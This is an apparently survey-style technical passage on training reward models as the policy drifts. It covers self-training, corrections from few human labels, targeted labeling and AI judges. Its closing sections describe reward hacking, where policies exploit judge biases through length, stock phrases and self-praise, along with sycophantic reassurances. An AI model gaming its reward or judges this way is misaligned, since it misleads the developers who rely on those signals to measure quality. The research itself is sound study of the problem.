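Always preferring the highest-scored response to the lowest creates a label even when the two are equally good. Wang, Wu and colleagues' method, SAVE, tries to avoid this by estimating the usual score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. A small extra output layer predicts this value, $V$, from the prompt. The current policy then writes 16 responses. Those that score above $V$ count as good and those below it as bad. If all of them fall on the same side, SAVE skips the prompt.

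With one good and one bad response, scored $r_+$ and $r_-$, the training loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_+ - V) - \log\sigma(V - r_-).$$

Training raises the good response's score and lowers the bad one's while holding $V$ fixed. The extra layer then learns to predict the average of the updated scores. After that, the policy trains on the updated rewards and generates the next set of responses.

In the color film example, $V$ was 5.375. Even the lowest-scored answer was above this, so SAVE would skip the prompt instead of training the reward model on a difference in wording. At the start of training, SAVE also ignores responses whose scores are less than 1.1 points from $V$. By the published formula, this margin shrinks to zero halfway through training, so it no longer excludes any responses after that.

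The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks. The reward model had 3 billion parameters, and the columns refer to the policies that supplied the responses.

| | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on existing labels | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Highest-scored against lowest-scored | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Average score of the 16 responses instead of $V$ | 69.0% | 68.6% |
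| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The fourth row is surprising because $V$ is trained to predict that average. One difference is that some scores nearly always fall above an average and some below it, so even sixteen equally good responses would be split into good and bad. A predicted value can be higher or lower than all sixteen scores.

SAVE beat more training on existing labels by only 0.3 and 0.9 points. Letting the policy change added 0.8 points with Qwen3, but about two thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, JudgeBench. With the smaller policy, accuracy on PPE Preference, which tests agreement with people's preferences, fell from 68.4% to 67.5%.

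The policies also improved. With the original reward model, Qwen3's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7%. This rose to 53.3% when the reward model and policy trained together, and to 54.2% when a new policy was trained with the finished reward model. The whole procedure took 29 hours instead of 26.

All six benchmarks use fixed responses, so Wang, Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model became more accurate on the policy's new outputs. SAVE cannot detect when the scores themselves are wrong. In the length example, $V$ is the score of a 400-word response, so longer responses count as good and shorter ones as bad.

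### Preferring the most common answer

Lang and colleagues' method, Reward Learning on Policy, has a second variant that creates synthetic preferences from the policy's responses. It assumes that if a policy answers the same question many times, the most common answer is probably right. As in the multi-view variant, the policy generates ten responses to each prompt. A smaller language model then groups responses that mean the same thing, by checking whether two responses imply each other. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, the method creates a preference pair. The preferred response is the highest-reward response in that group, and the rejected one is a random response from outside it.

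This excludes most open-ended prompts. When Lang and colleagues asked which fruit would go well in a fruit salad, the largest group contained only two of the ten responses, compared with six when they asked why the sky is blue. After creating the pairs, they retrained the reward model on both the human and synthetic preferences, then retrained the policy.

The table compares this with other ways of labeling the policy's responses. Accuracy is agreement with a language model that simulates human annotators. The win rate is measured on AlpacaFarm, where PPO with the original reward model reached 46.8%.

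| | Label accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy compares two responses | 52% | 46.0% |
| The reward model compares two responses | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, all prompts | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, at least half of the responses | 59% | 50.2% |

The full method also beat PPO with human judges, by 57.4% to 55.1%, and on two smaller sets of prompts, by 3 and 5 points. But labels that are right 59% of the time contain very little information. If the errors were random, 1,000 such labels would be worth about 32 correct ones, according to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for noisy labels. Labels that were right only 56% of the time still gave a higher win rate than PPO, so part of the gain may come from training both models a second time.

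The errors are probably not random either, because the reward model picks the preferred response from the largest group, and its biases influence that choice. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. In the length example, 400-word responses with the same meaning would form one group, and the method would label the longest one as preferred.

Ackermann and colleagues later reimplemented the method and tested it on summaries, where it did worse than PPO. Its average win rate was 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points between runs, compared with 62.9% and 2.7 points for PPO. With so much variation, the difference could be chance, but the new test doesn't confirm the original gain. Different tasks, models or implementation details could also explain why the results differ.

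### When self-training should help

Wei, Shen and colleagues showed in 2021 how a student can become more accurate than its teacher. Their theory assumes that similar examples usually have the same true label, and that the teacher's mistakes are a minority surrounded by correctly labeled examples. If training also makes the student treat similar examples alike, the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. In the length example, the teacher mislabels almost every new pair, so there are too few correct labels nearby to outweigh the mistakes.

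Kumar, Ma and Liang proved in 2020 that self-training can also adapt a model to gradual changes in the data. The proof assumes that the model separates the two classes by a margin and that each step moves the examples of a class by less than that margin. It also assumes that the proportion of examples in each class stays the same, which randomly ordering each pair ensures. The model must train on hard labels, because it learns nothing from its own soft labels. Even under these conditions, the proven upper bound on the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

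This suggests retraining the reward model at many checkpoints instead of once at the end, because the outputs change less between checkpoints. Even then, the length example violates the conditions. Suppose people like 250 words best. They prefer a 260-word response to a 230-word one, but a 240-word response to a 270-word one. Adding 10 words to each response reverses their preference, yet the reward model scores the longer response higher in both pairs. However slowly the policy changes, the labels become wrong once its responses pass 250 words, and each round of self-training makes the reward model more confident in those wrong labels.

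## How far can a few fresh human labels correct many machine labels?

Self-training fails in the length example because no label shows that people prefer the shorter of two responses of about 400 words. A few human labels on the new outputs would show this. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs from the current policy, and a teacher labels another 10,000. If developers pool the labels, the human ones make up about 1% of the data. For pairs of 375 and 425 words, where the teacher always picks the longer response, the reward model's average loss on the pooled labels is 0.32, although the true loss is 1.31. Developers can make better use of the human labels by measuring the teacher's error with them and then subtracting it.

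### Subtracting the teacher's error

To do this, the teacher must also label the $n$ pairs that people labeled. Let $L_n$ be the average loss on the human labels, $L_n^f$ the average loss on the teacher's labels for the same pairs, and $L_N^f$ the average loss on the teacher's labels for $N$ other pairs. The prediction-powered loss is

$$L_n + \lambda\,\big(L_N^f - L_n^f\big).$$

The expression comes from prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for estimating averages and similar quantities. Both terms in parentheses estimate the average loss under the teacher's labels, so their expected difference is zero, however bad the teacher is. The expected value of the whole expression is therefore the risk for any fixed $\lambda$. In the length example, it is $1.31 + \lambda(0.31 - 0.31) = 1.31$.

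Adding a term with an expected value of zero helps because it offsets chance differences between the 100 human-labeled pairs and the other 10,000. Suppose people disagree with the reward model on 30 of the 100 pairs, and the teacher disagrees with it on 22 of them but on only 20% of the other 10,000. The 100 pairs were apparently a little harder than average, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimated error rate falls from 30% to 28%. This adjustment makes the estimate more precise if people and the teacher tend to disagree with the reward model on the same pairs. If their disagreements are unrelated, it only adds noise.

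Both sets of pairs must come from the same distribution. Suppose the human labels are for old pairs of 125 and 175 words instead. People and the teacher both choose the longer response, so $L_n$ and $L_n^f$ are both 0.31. The teacher's labels on the new pairs also give a loss of 0.31, so the formula gives 0.31 for any $\lambda$, but the true loss on the new pairs is still 1.31.

The teacher also can't have learned from the human labels meant to correct it. If it has memorized them, $L_n^f$ equals $L_n$, and with $\lambda = 1$ only the teacher's labels on the other pairs remain. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeDPO* that self-training has this problem. Developers can avoid it by freezing the teacher before they collect the human labels.

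### Doubly robust losses

Setting $\lambda = N/(N+n)$ gives the doubly robust loss, which Zhu and colleagues applied to self-training in 2023. It can be rearranged as

$$L_{N+n}^f + \big(L_n - L_n^f\big),$$

the average loss on the teacher's labels for all the pairs, plus the gap measured on the human-labeled ones. Statisticians developed such estimators for missing data. A model fills in the missing values, and the observed values, weighted by how likely each was to be observed, correct the model. The estimate approaches the right answer if either the model or the probabilities are right. Developers who choose at random which pairs people label know the probabilities, so they can afford a bad teacher.

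DeDPO uses this loss to train image generators by direct preference optimization. Pham and colleagues show that it amounts to changing the labels. Let $z$ be the human label, 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is, and let $f$ be the teacher's label. The training target for a human-labeled pair is then

$$f + \frac{N+n}{n}\,(z - f).$$

If people label a quarter of the pairs, each correction is multiplied by 4. A pair that the teacher wrongly labeled 0 then gets a target of 4, and one that it wrongly labeled 1 gets a target of −3. If people label only 1% of the pairs, these targets become 100 and −99. Because the targets fall outside the range from 0 to 1, the loss on a corrected pair keeps falling without limit as the model's prediction becomes more extreme. A flexible model can therefore reduce its loss by memorizing the few corrected pairs, a problem that negative weights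 also cause in positive-unlabeled learning.

### A limit on what machine labels can add

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out how precise such corrections can be. They study the gradient, since that is what changes the model. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the gradient from one human-labeled pair, $\sigma_f^2$ the variance with the teacher's label, and $C$ the covariance of the two on the same pair. The expected squared error of the prediction-powered gradient is

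$$\frac{\sigma^2 - 2\lambda C + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

Suppose both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.8 and people label 100 pairs. The error is 0.01 with human labels alone ($\lambda = 0$). With unlimited teacher labels it is 0.004 at $\lambda = 1$ and lowest, at 0.0036, when $\lambda = 0.8$. In general, the error of this unbiased estimate can't fall below

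$$\frac{S}{n}, \qquad S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

With 10,000 teacher labels, the error is 0.00366, and a million more would hardly change it. Combined with the teacher labels, the 100 human labels are as informative as 278 human labels alone, and only more human labels or a better teacher can improve on that.

To see how good the teacher must be, suppose it mislabels a fraction $\rho$ of pairs at random. Early in training, when the reward model gives both responses about a 50% chance, the correlation between the two gradients is about $1 - 2\rho$. The table shows how many human labels alone would give the same precision as 100 human labels combined with unlimited teacher labels.

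| Teacher's error rate | Correlation | With the best $\lambda$ | With $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 526 | 500 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 278 | 250 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 156 | 125 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 104 | 63 |

A teacher that is wrong 40% of the time is nearly useless with the best $\lambda$ and harmful with $\lambda = 1$, even though the estimate is unbiased either way. Finding the best $\lambda$ also requires human labels, and Mani and colleagues showed in 2025 that tuning it can be worse than ignoring the teacher if the correlation is too low for the number of human labels. For evaluation, Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

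Pham and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. They held the number of human-labeled image pairs at about 1,200 and increased the number of machine-labeled pairs from 3,000 to 98,000. They scored the generated images with a model that predicts which images people like. With DeDPO's correction, the score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96. Without it, the score fell from 21.82 with 8,000 machine-labeled pairs to 21.69 with 98,000.

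### Accepting some bias

ABC-Align gets below the limit by giving up unbiasedness. Writing $g$ for the gradient of each of the three losses, it uses

$$a\,g_n + b\,g_N^f + (1-a-b)\,g_n^f.$$

With $a = 1$ this is the unbiased estimate, and with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ it uses only the teacher's labels. If $B$ is the size of the difference between the expected gradients under teacher and human labels, the bias is $(1-a)B$. With unlimited teacher labels, the best choice is

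$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}, \qquad b = 1 - a + a\,\frac{C}{\sigma_f^2}, \qquad \text{error} = a\,\frac{S}{n}.$$

For a squared bias of 0.001 and the same numbers as before, $a$ is 0.22, $b$ is 0.96 and the error is about 0.0008, less than a quarter of the unbiased limit. However, ignoring the human labels would give an error of 0.001, which is almost as good.

| Squared bias of the teacher | Teacher labels only | Best unbiased estimate | Best biased estimate | Weight $a$ |
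|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0036 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | 0.0008 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.0026 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 0.97 |

The method helps most when the teacher's squared bias is close to the unbiased limit, where it halves the error. It helps little when drift has made the teacher badly wrong. For example, for the pair of 375 and 425 words, the human and teacher gradients have sizes 0.73 and 0.27 and point in opposite directions, so their squared difference is 1. With the other numbers unchanged, $a$ would be above 0.99 and the method would be nearly the same as the unbiased one.

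Comparing squared bias with variance at a single step also understates the harm from bias, because random errors partly cancel over many steps while a bias pushes the model in the same direction every time. For this reason, Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that gradually removes the bias.

$B$, $S$ and $C$ are unknown in practice, so ABC-Align has to learn the weights during training. It splits each batch of human-labeled pairs in half and compares the human and teacher gradients within each half. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so multiplying quantities from the two halves keeps noise from counting as bias.

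### Tests on reward models

For their main test, Frankel and colleagues used a dataset of about 80,000 comparisons and trained only the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter language model. In the hardest setting, they kept the human labels on 1% of the pairs and randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels to imitate a teacher's errors. With their method, the reward model reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs. It reached 70% with PP-SSL, an unbiased method from 2025 that tunes $\lambda$ during training, and 64% with the human labels alone.

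Part of that gap may come from how PP-SSL tunes $\lambda$. In a separate test with 5% human labels and 10% flips, PP-SSL reached about 64%, but the best fixed $\lambda$ reached 67%. The best fixed biased mixture reached 69%, and ABC-Align's own tuning reached 68%. Allowing bias therefore added about 2 points to the best unbiased result. These accuracies are all well below the 77% from the main test, even though the separate test had more human labels and fewer flips, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

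Random flips are also a mild kind of error, so Frankel and colleagues tried real models as teachers. Their labels differed from people's mostly on style, such as length and formatting. People labeled 5% of the pairs.

| Teacher | Agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
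| Qwen2.5 0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every teacher. But differences of a few points could be noise, since the second teacher gave a better result than the first despite agreeing with people less often.

The last row is strange because the method reached 71% with a teacher that agreed with people half the time. Such a teacher provides no information about people's preferences, so the method should have fallen back on the human labels and reached about 66%, as PP-SSL did.

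One possible explanation is that the teacher prevented overfitting. The scoring layer has about 3,000 adjustable weights, and there were only about 3,900 human labels to fit them. If the untrained teacher's verdicts are close to 50%, the loss on its labels is close to

$$\log\big(e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2}\big),$$

which is lowest when the lead $\Delta$ is zero. Training on these labels therefore pulls the scores of two responses together across tens of thousands of pairs, which discourages the large leads that come from memorizing a few thousand labels. Replacing the teacher with a constant 50% would test this. If accuracy still reached 71%, ordinary protection against overfitting would account for the gain.

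DeDPO's results are closer to what the theory predicts. One of its teachers, the image-and-text model CLIP, agreed with people on only about half of the pairs. Adding CLIP's labels and the correction to the human labels clearly raised the image score in one of four settings (from 21.76 to 21.90) and left it equal or slightly lower in the other three. With a teacher that agreed with people about 80% of the time, the score rose in all four settings. It roughly matched or exceeded the score from training on human labels for every pair, with a quarter as many human labels.

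None of these reward model tests involved policy drift, since the human-labeled and teacher-labeled pairs came from the same fixed dataset. Frankel and colleagues ran one test with a changing policy, on grade-school math problems. At every step, an answer key graded the policy's current solutions to some of the problems, and a reward model graded the rest. When the answer key covered 5% of the problems, the policy solved 72.1% of held-out problems, and when it covered 30%, the policy solved 75.2%. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind. Human annotators could hardly supply correct labels on current outputs at every step, as the answer key did.

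### When people labeled another policy's responses

Human labels often cover an earlier policy, while the teacher labels the current one. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, handle this by weighting the correction. With $\ell_i$ as the loss on pair $i$ under the human label and $\ell_i^f$ as the loss under the teacher's, the training loss is

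$$L_N^f + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(\ell_i - \ell_i^f\big).$$

Here $w_i$ is the pair's importance weight, where the old policy produced the responses that people labeled and the new policy produced the responses that the teacher labeled. These weights can vary enormously, but they multiply only the differences between the human and teacher losses. If the human and teacher labels agree on 90% of the human-labeled pairs, 90% of the terms are zero, whatever their weights. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the contribution from having only $n$ human labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement. Reducing $\nu$ by a factor of ten therefore shrinks this contribution as much as collecting ten times as many human labels.

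The bound assumes that disagreement is rare on every kind of pair, including new ones. In the length example, the teacher agrees with people on all the old pairs, so every term in the correction is zero, whatever its weight, and the estimated loss stays at 0.31.

Xia and colleagues also propose a doubly robust method that estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to those of a reference policy. Its error includes the teacher's error multiplied by the error in the estimated probability ratios. If developers know both policies' probabilities exactly, this product is zero even if the teacher is inaccurate. The method still needs old responses that resemble the new ones.

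The tests of the weighted loss did not involve drift. Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in each dataset at random, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. Because those pairs were a random sample of the same data, every weight was 1. On a task of completing movie reviews, with GPT-4o mini standing in for the human annotator, the policy trained with the weighted loss beat its starting version 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% when all the labels were pooled and 96.1% when every pair had its true label.

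Xia and colleagues had no comparison that used only the true 20% of labels, so these results don't show whether the flipped labels helped. A policy trained on the true labels alone might have done just as well. Their loss sets $\lambda$ to 1, which makes the gradient noisier early in training than human labels alone would when the teacher is wrong 40% of the time.

### Choosing which pairs people label

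Scarce human labels seem wasted on pairs that the teacher model has already labeled correctly, so *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs that the teacher probably mislabeled. The teacher, GPT-4o, first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on these labels. Some labels go against the patterns that the reward model learned from the others, so it gives the supposedly worse response a higher score. The method reverses the labels that these scores contradict most strongly and sends the next most suspicious ones to people. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the machine labels that the previous model's scores most clearly supported. This cycle then repeats.

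On a dialogue dataset, human labels on 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On a summarization dataset, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Per human label, accuracy rose about 16 times as much as with randomly chosen pairs on the first dataset and 5 times as much on the second. Five rounds of the procedure left accuracy almost unchanged when there were no human labels. Accuracy also stayed almost unchanged when human labels were included but not repeated and doubtful machine labels were kept, presumably because the machine labels far outnumbered the human ones.

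Xu and colleagues used fixed datasets, and their method for finding mistakes depends on most labels being right. In the length example, suppose the teacher favors the longer response in 95% of new pairs and correctly favors the shorter one in the other 5%. The reward model learns to prefer length, so the correct labels look suspicious, and the method may reverse some of them without human review. The procedure would catch this problem because, before the first round, people check a small sample (less than 0.1% of the data) of the labels that the reward model agrees with most. Here they would disagree with nearly all of them.

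Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, select some of the policy's own outputs for an expert to label. Their method, UGDA, trains a policy against the average score of several reward models and saves the responses. It keeps the half on which the reward models disagree most, then the half of those whose gradients best match those of a validation set, on the grounds that these responses matter most for training the policy. An expert rates the selected quarter from 1 to 5, the reward models train on these ratings, and the policy trains again.

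A larger reward model served as the gold standard. On requests for help, it gave the final policy's responses an average score of 0.83 when the reward models were refined on responses selected by their disagreement, 0.69 when they were refined on a random quarter of the responses, and 0.62 without any new labels. The reward model's accuracy on the original dataset's test pairs was 69.3% after selection by disagreement and 66.4% after random selection, but Sun and colleagues did not report accuracy on the new policy's outputs. GPT-4 acted as the expert in these tests, after a check in which its ratings matched people's 84% to 90% of the time. The study therefore shows that choosing which current outputs to label helps, but not how many human labels this would save. Selecting by disagreement can also miss errors that all the reward models share.

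The prediction-powered correction assumes that the labeled pairs are a random sample. Targeted labeling violates this assumption, but weighting can fix the problem. If people label 10% of the pairs that look doubtful and 1% of the others, weighting the labeled pairs by 10 and 100 respectively makes them represent the full set again. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, use such weights to rank language models when earlier votes influence which models people compare next. In simulations, their method lowered the cost of evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that some random sampling must continue as long as the judge is imperfect, because weighting can't correct the judge's mistakes on a kind of output that people never label.

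### How many fresh labels it takes

Human labels on the policy's current outputs show whether the reward model is right about what it is scoring now, while old labels add precision about responses the policy may no longer write. A small number of fresh labels can detect a serious problem. For example, 100 randomly chosen pairs would be enough to notice a fall in accuracy from 76% to 58%, the difference Dai and colleagues found between supported and unsupported responses, because the standard error would be about 5 percentage points.

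Repairing the reward model usually takes more human labels, though probably fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to beat chance when trained from scratch. An accurate teacher can reduce the number of human labels needed to between a third and a half.

Fresh labels also become outdated as training continues. Suppose people prefer 250-word responses, and annotators compare 1,000 pairs when the policy averages 200 words. They will mostly choose the longer response, and their labels will provide little information about preferences once the policy passes 250 words. Labeling 100 pairs at each of ten checkpoints costs the same and would catch the shift toward preferring shorter responses.

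## What does feedback from another AI model add?

People can compare only a small share of the policy's new responses, but another language model can compare them throughout training. In AI feedback, this second model acts as a judge, picking the better of two current responses according to written instructions. Developers then train a reward model on these choices or use the judge's scores directly as the reward.

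### Written principles instead of annotators

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used feedback from an AI model to make an assistant less harmful without human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles for judging responses, such as preferring the one that a wise, ethical and polite person would give. After some supervised training, the policy generated two responses to each of 182,831 provocative prompts. A separate model received each pair with a randomly chosen principle and gave the probability that each response was better. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these probabilities and on 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used it to train the policy with reinforcement learning. The pairs came from the policy as it was just before reinforcement learning, so the reward model's training data resembled the policy's outputs at least early in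 that training.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm. The comparison is a little unfair to the second policy, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a response that explained its refusal over an evasive one, while the older human labels had probably favored evasive responses. But it also shows that written principles are useful when developers change their minds about what a good response is, because they can rewrite a principle and relabel everything without hiring annotators again.

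In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared human and AI feedback. They took existing pairs of responses and trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from a large language model. The language model saw each pair in both orders and explained its reasoning before choosing. People then rated the policies trained against the two reward models.

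| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the starting policy's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless responses (starting policy: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human comparisons of summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |

Lee and colleagues found that AI labels gave a less accurate reward model than human labels but an equally good policy. Combining both kinds of label did not beat human labels alone. They chose which checkpoints to evaluate partly by manually reading responses, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when training continues without human checks. The labeled pairs also came from fixed datasets, so this part of the study didn't test whether an AI judge stays accurate as the policy changes.

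### Labels that follow the policy

A reward model that labels new outputs itself has little information beyond the old comparisons. An AI judge adds information from its own training, which could show whether people like or dislike long-winded 400-word responses. Language models train on editing advice, reviews and complaints about rambling answers, and that text would be different if people liked such responses. Most reward models also start from a pretrained language model, but fitting the old comparisons ties their scores to whatever distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones in that data.

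Judges are also cheap enough to use throughout training. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost about 6 cents, less than a tenth of the cost of human annotation. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five newer judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* and found a median price of $1.50 per 1,000 verdicts. At that price, judging each of the million responses in Huang and colleagues' summarization run once would cost about $1,500.

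Lee and colleagues also used the judge's scores directly as the reward, with a small language model rating each of the current policy's summaries from 1 to 10. People preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small model's labels had trained a reward model. When the two trained policies were compared with each other, the one trained on direct scores won 60% of comparisons, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring did better because the judge's preferences no longer pass through a second model, and because there is no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. They didn't test these reasons separately, which would have required retraining the reward model on the judge's labels for new pairs of summaries as the policy changed.

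Developers now also use judges to evaluate models and to grade responses against rubrics, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. A rubric is a prompt-specific list of criteria, such as "mentions the main side effects". The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

A reward model trained on the old policy's outputs becomes less accurate as the policy changes. A judge model that never trained on those outputs can't become outdated in this way, but it can still misjudge the new policy's outputs.

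### Measured errors

Many judges favor whichever response comes first. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the responses changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for the five from 2026. These figures exclude changes that also occur when the same question is repeated. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that a panel of older open-weight models reversed 55.4% of its verdicts when the order changed. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results removes the preference.

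*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compares AI judges' preference for longer responses with people's. The preference was 11.3 points stronger in GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 points stronger in Llama 3.3 70B than in people, but about 2 points weaker in two smaller models. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. Newer judges can err in the other direction. All five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were so biased against padding that they rejected better answers because of it.

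Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge one another's responses, but no model judged its own. Every family got more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiar wording may explain much of this gap. Judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability, and adjusting for this shrank the estimated effect by 61%.

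Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone biased the 2026 judges too. Some of this effect may be justified, since the rewriting could have made the answers less clear. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a related bias, sycophancy, as a preference for responses that flatter or agree with the user whether or not they are true. Bai and colleagues saw something similar in policies that trained too long against the AI-labeled reward model. These policies added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to provocative prompts.

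Counting changed verdicts misses some of the bias. For several of these cues, a typical decision model gave the same verdict on about a fifth of prompts even though its probability moved by more than 10 percentage points. A policy rewarded with that probability would still be trained on the difference.

### Errors a policy can exploit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

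$$J(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $r^*$ is the true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias toward features of the response, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Over many responses the noise averages out. The bias doesn't, and the policy can raise its reward by writing responses with a larger $B$.

Suppose one judge picks the wrong response in 20% of pairs, at random. The policy still improves, but more slowly, because the better response usually wins. Another judge always prefers a response that contains a certain stock phrase, and otherwise makes no mistakes. If 5% of responses contain the phrase, regardless of their quality, this judge is wrong on about 5% of pairs and looks much more accurate than the first. But training makes the phrase more common. When half the responses contain it, the judge is wrong on 25% of pairs. When every answer users get contains the phrase, the judge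 makes no mistakes on the policy's pairs, because both responses in each pair contain it.

Position bias is fairly harmless in training because the policy can't control the order in which the judge sees its responses, though it can control their length and tone.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which kind of worthless answer a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produces each kind by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, a kind that makes up 0.1% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.2 undeserved rewards per step, while one that makes up 4% and is accepted 30% of the time earns about 3. The judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to what the policy would exploit. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the kind with the highest product always came first,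 while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

Counting known flaws is a good use for unlabeled outputs because it takes no human labels, but it can't find flaws that nobody has listed. Lyu and colleagues also had to add the worthless answers to the policy's fine-tuning data, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses were worthless.

Wang and colleagues instead built a bias into the judge by adding a bonus for one feature to its score. On an instruction-following task, the policy began exploiting a bonus for certain words after 116 steps and a bonus for praising its own answer after 478. The policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On a separate test of instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. In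 two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the bonus.

### Policies graded by a stronger judge

Nobody knows $B$ for real judges, so researchers compare the training judge with a better one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions using rubrics and two judges, one weak (GPT-4o-mini) and one strong (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular checkpoints, they counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models.

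| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medical | 39% | 65% |
| Weak judge, science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong judge, medical | 15–21% throughout | |
| Strong judge, science | 19–28% throughout | |

On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

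Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were when the rubric was removed from the prompt. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time real improvement stopped.

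This check would miss a bad rubric, and a strong judge doesn't fix one either. After the policy was trained with the strong judge, frontier models preferred it to the original model when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model when they graded without the rubric. The rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

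A second judge can also share the first one's bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's as the sign of exploitation, on the grounds that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's curve by a constant. That is true if the bias adds the same amount to every response, but a bias can also grow with length. If both judges add the same number of points for each word, the gap stays at zero even when the policy exploits this by writing longer responses.

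Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a worse version of this problem. They trained judges of various sizes to imitate a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and trained policies against them. When the judges answered immediately, every policy's score from the gold judge eventually fell, and a larger judge only delayed the fall. When the judges reasoned first, the score kept rising. This seems to be the opposite of what Raychev and colleagues found for stories.

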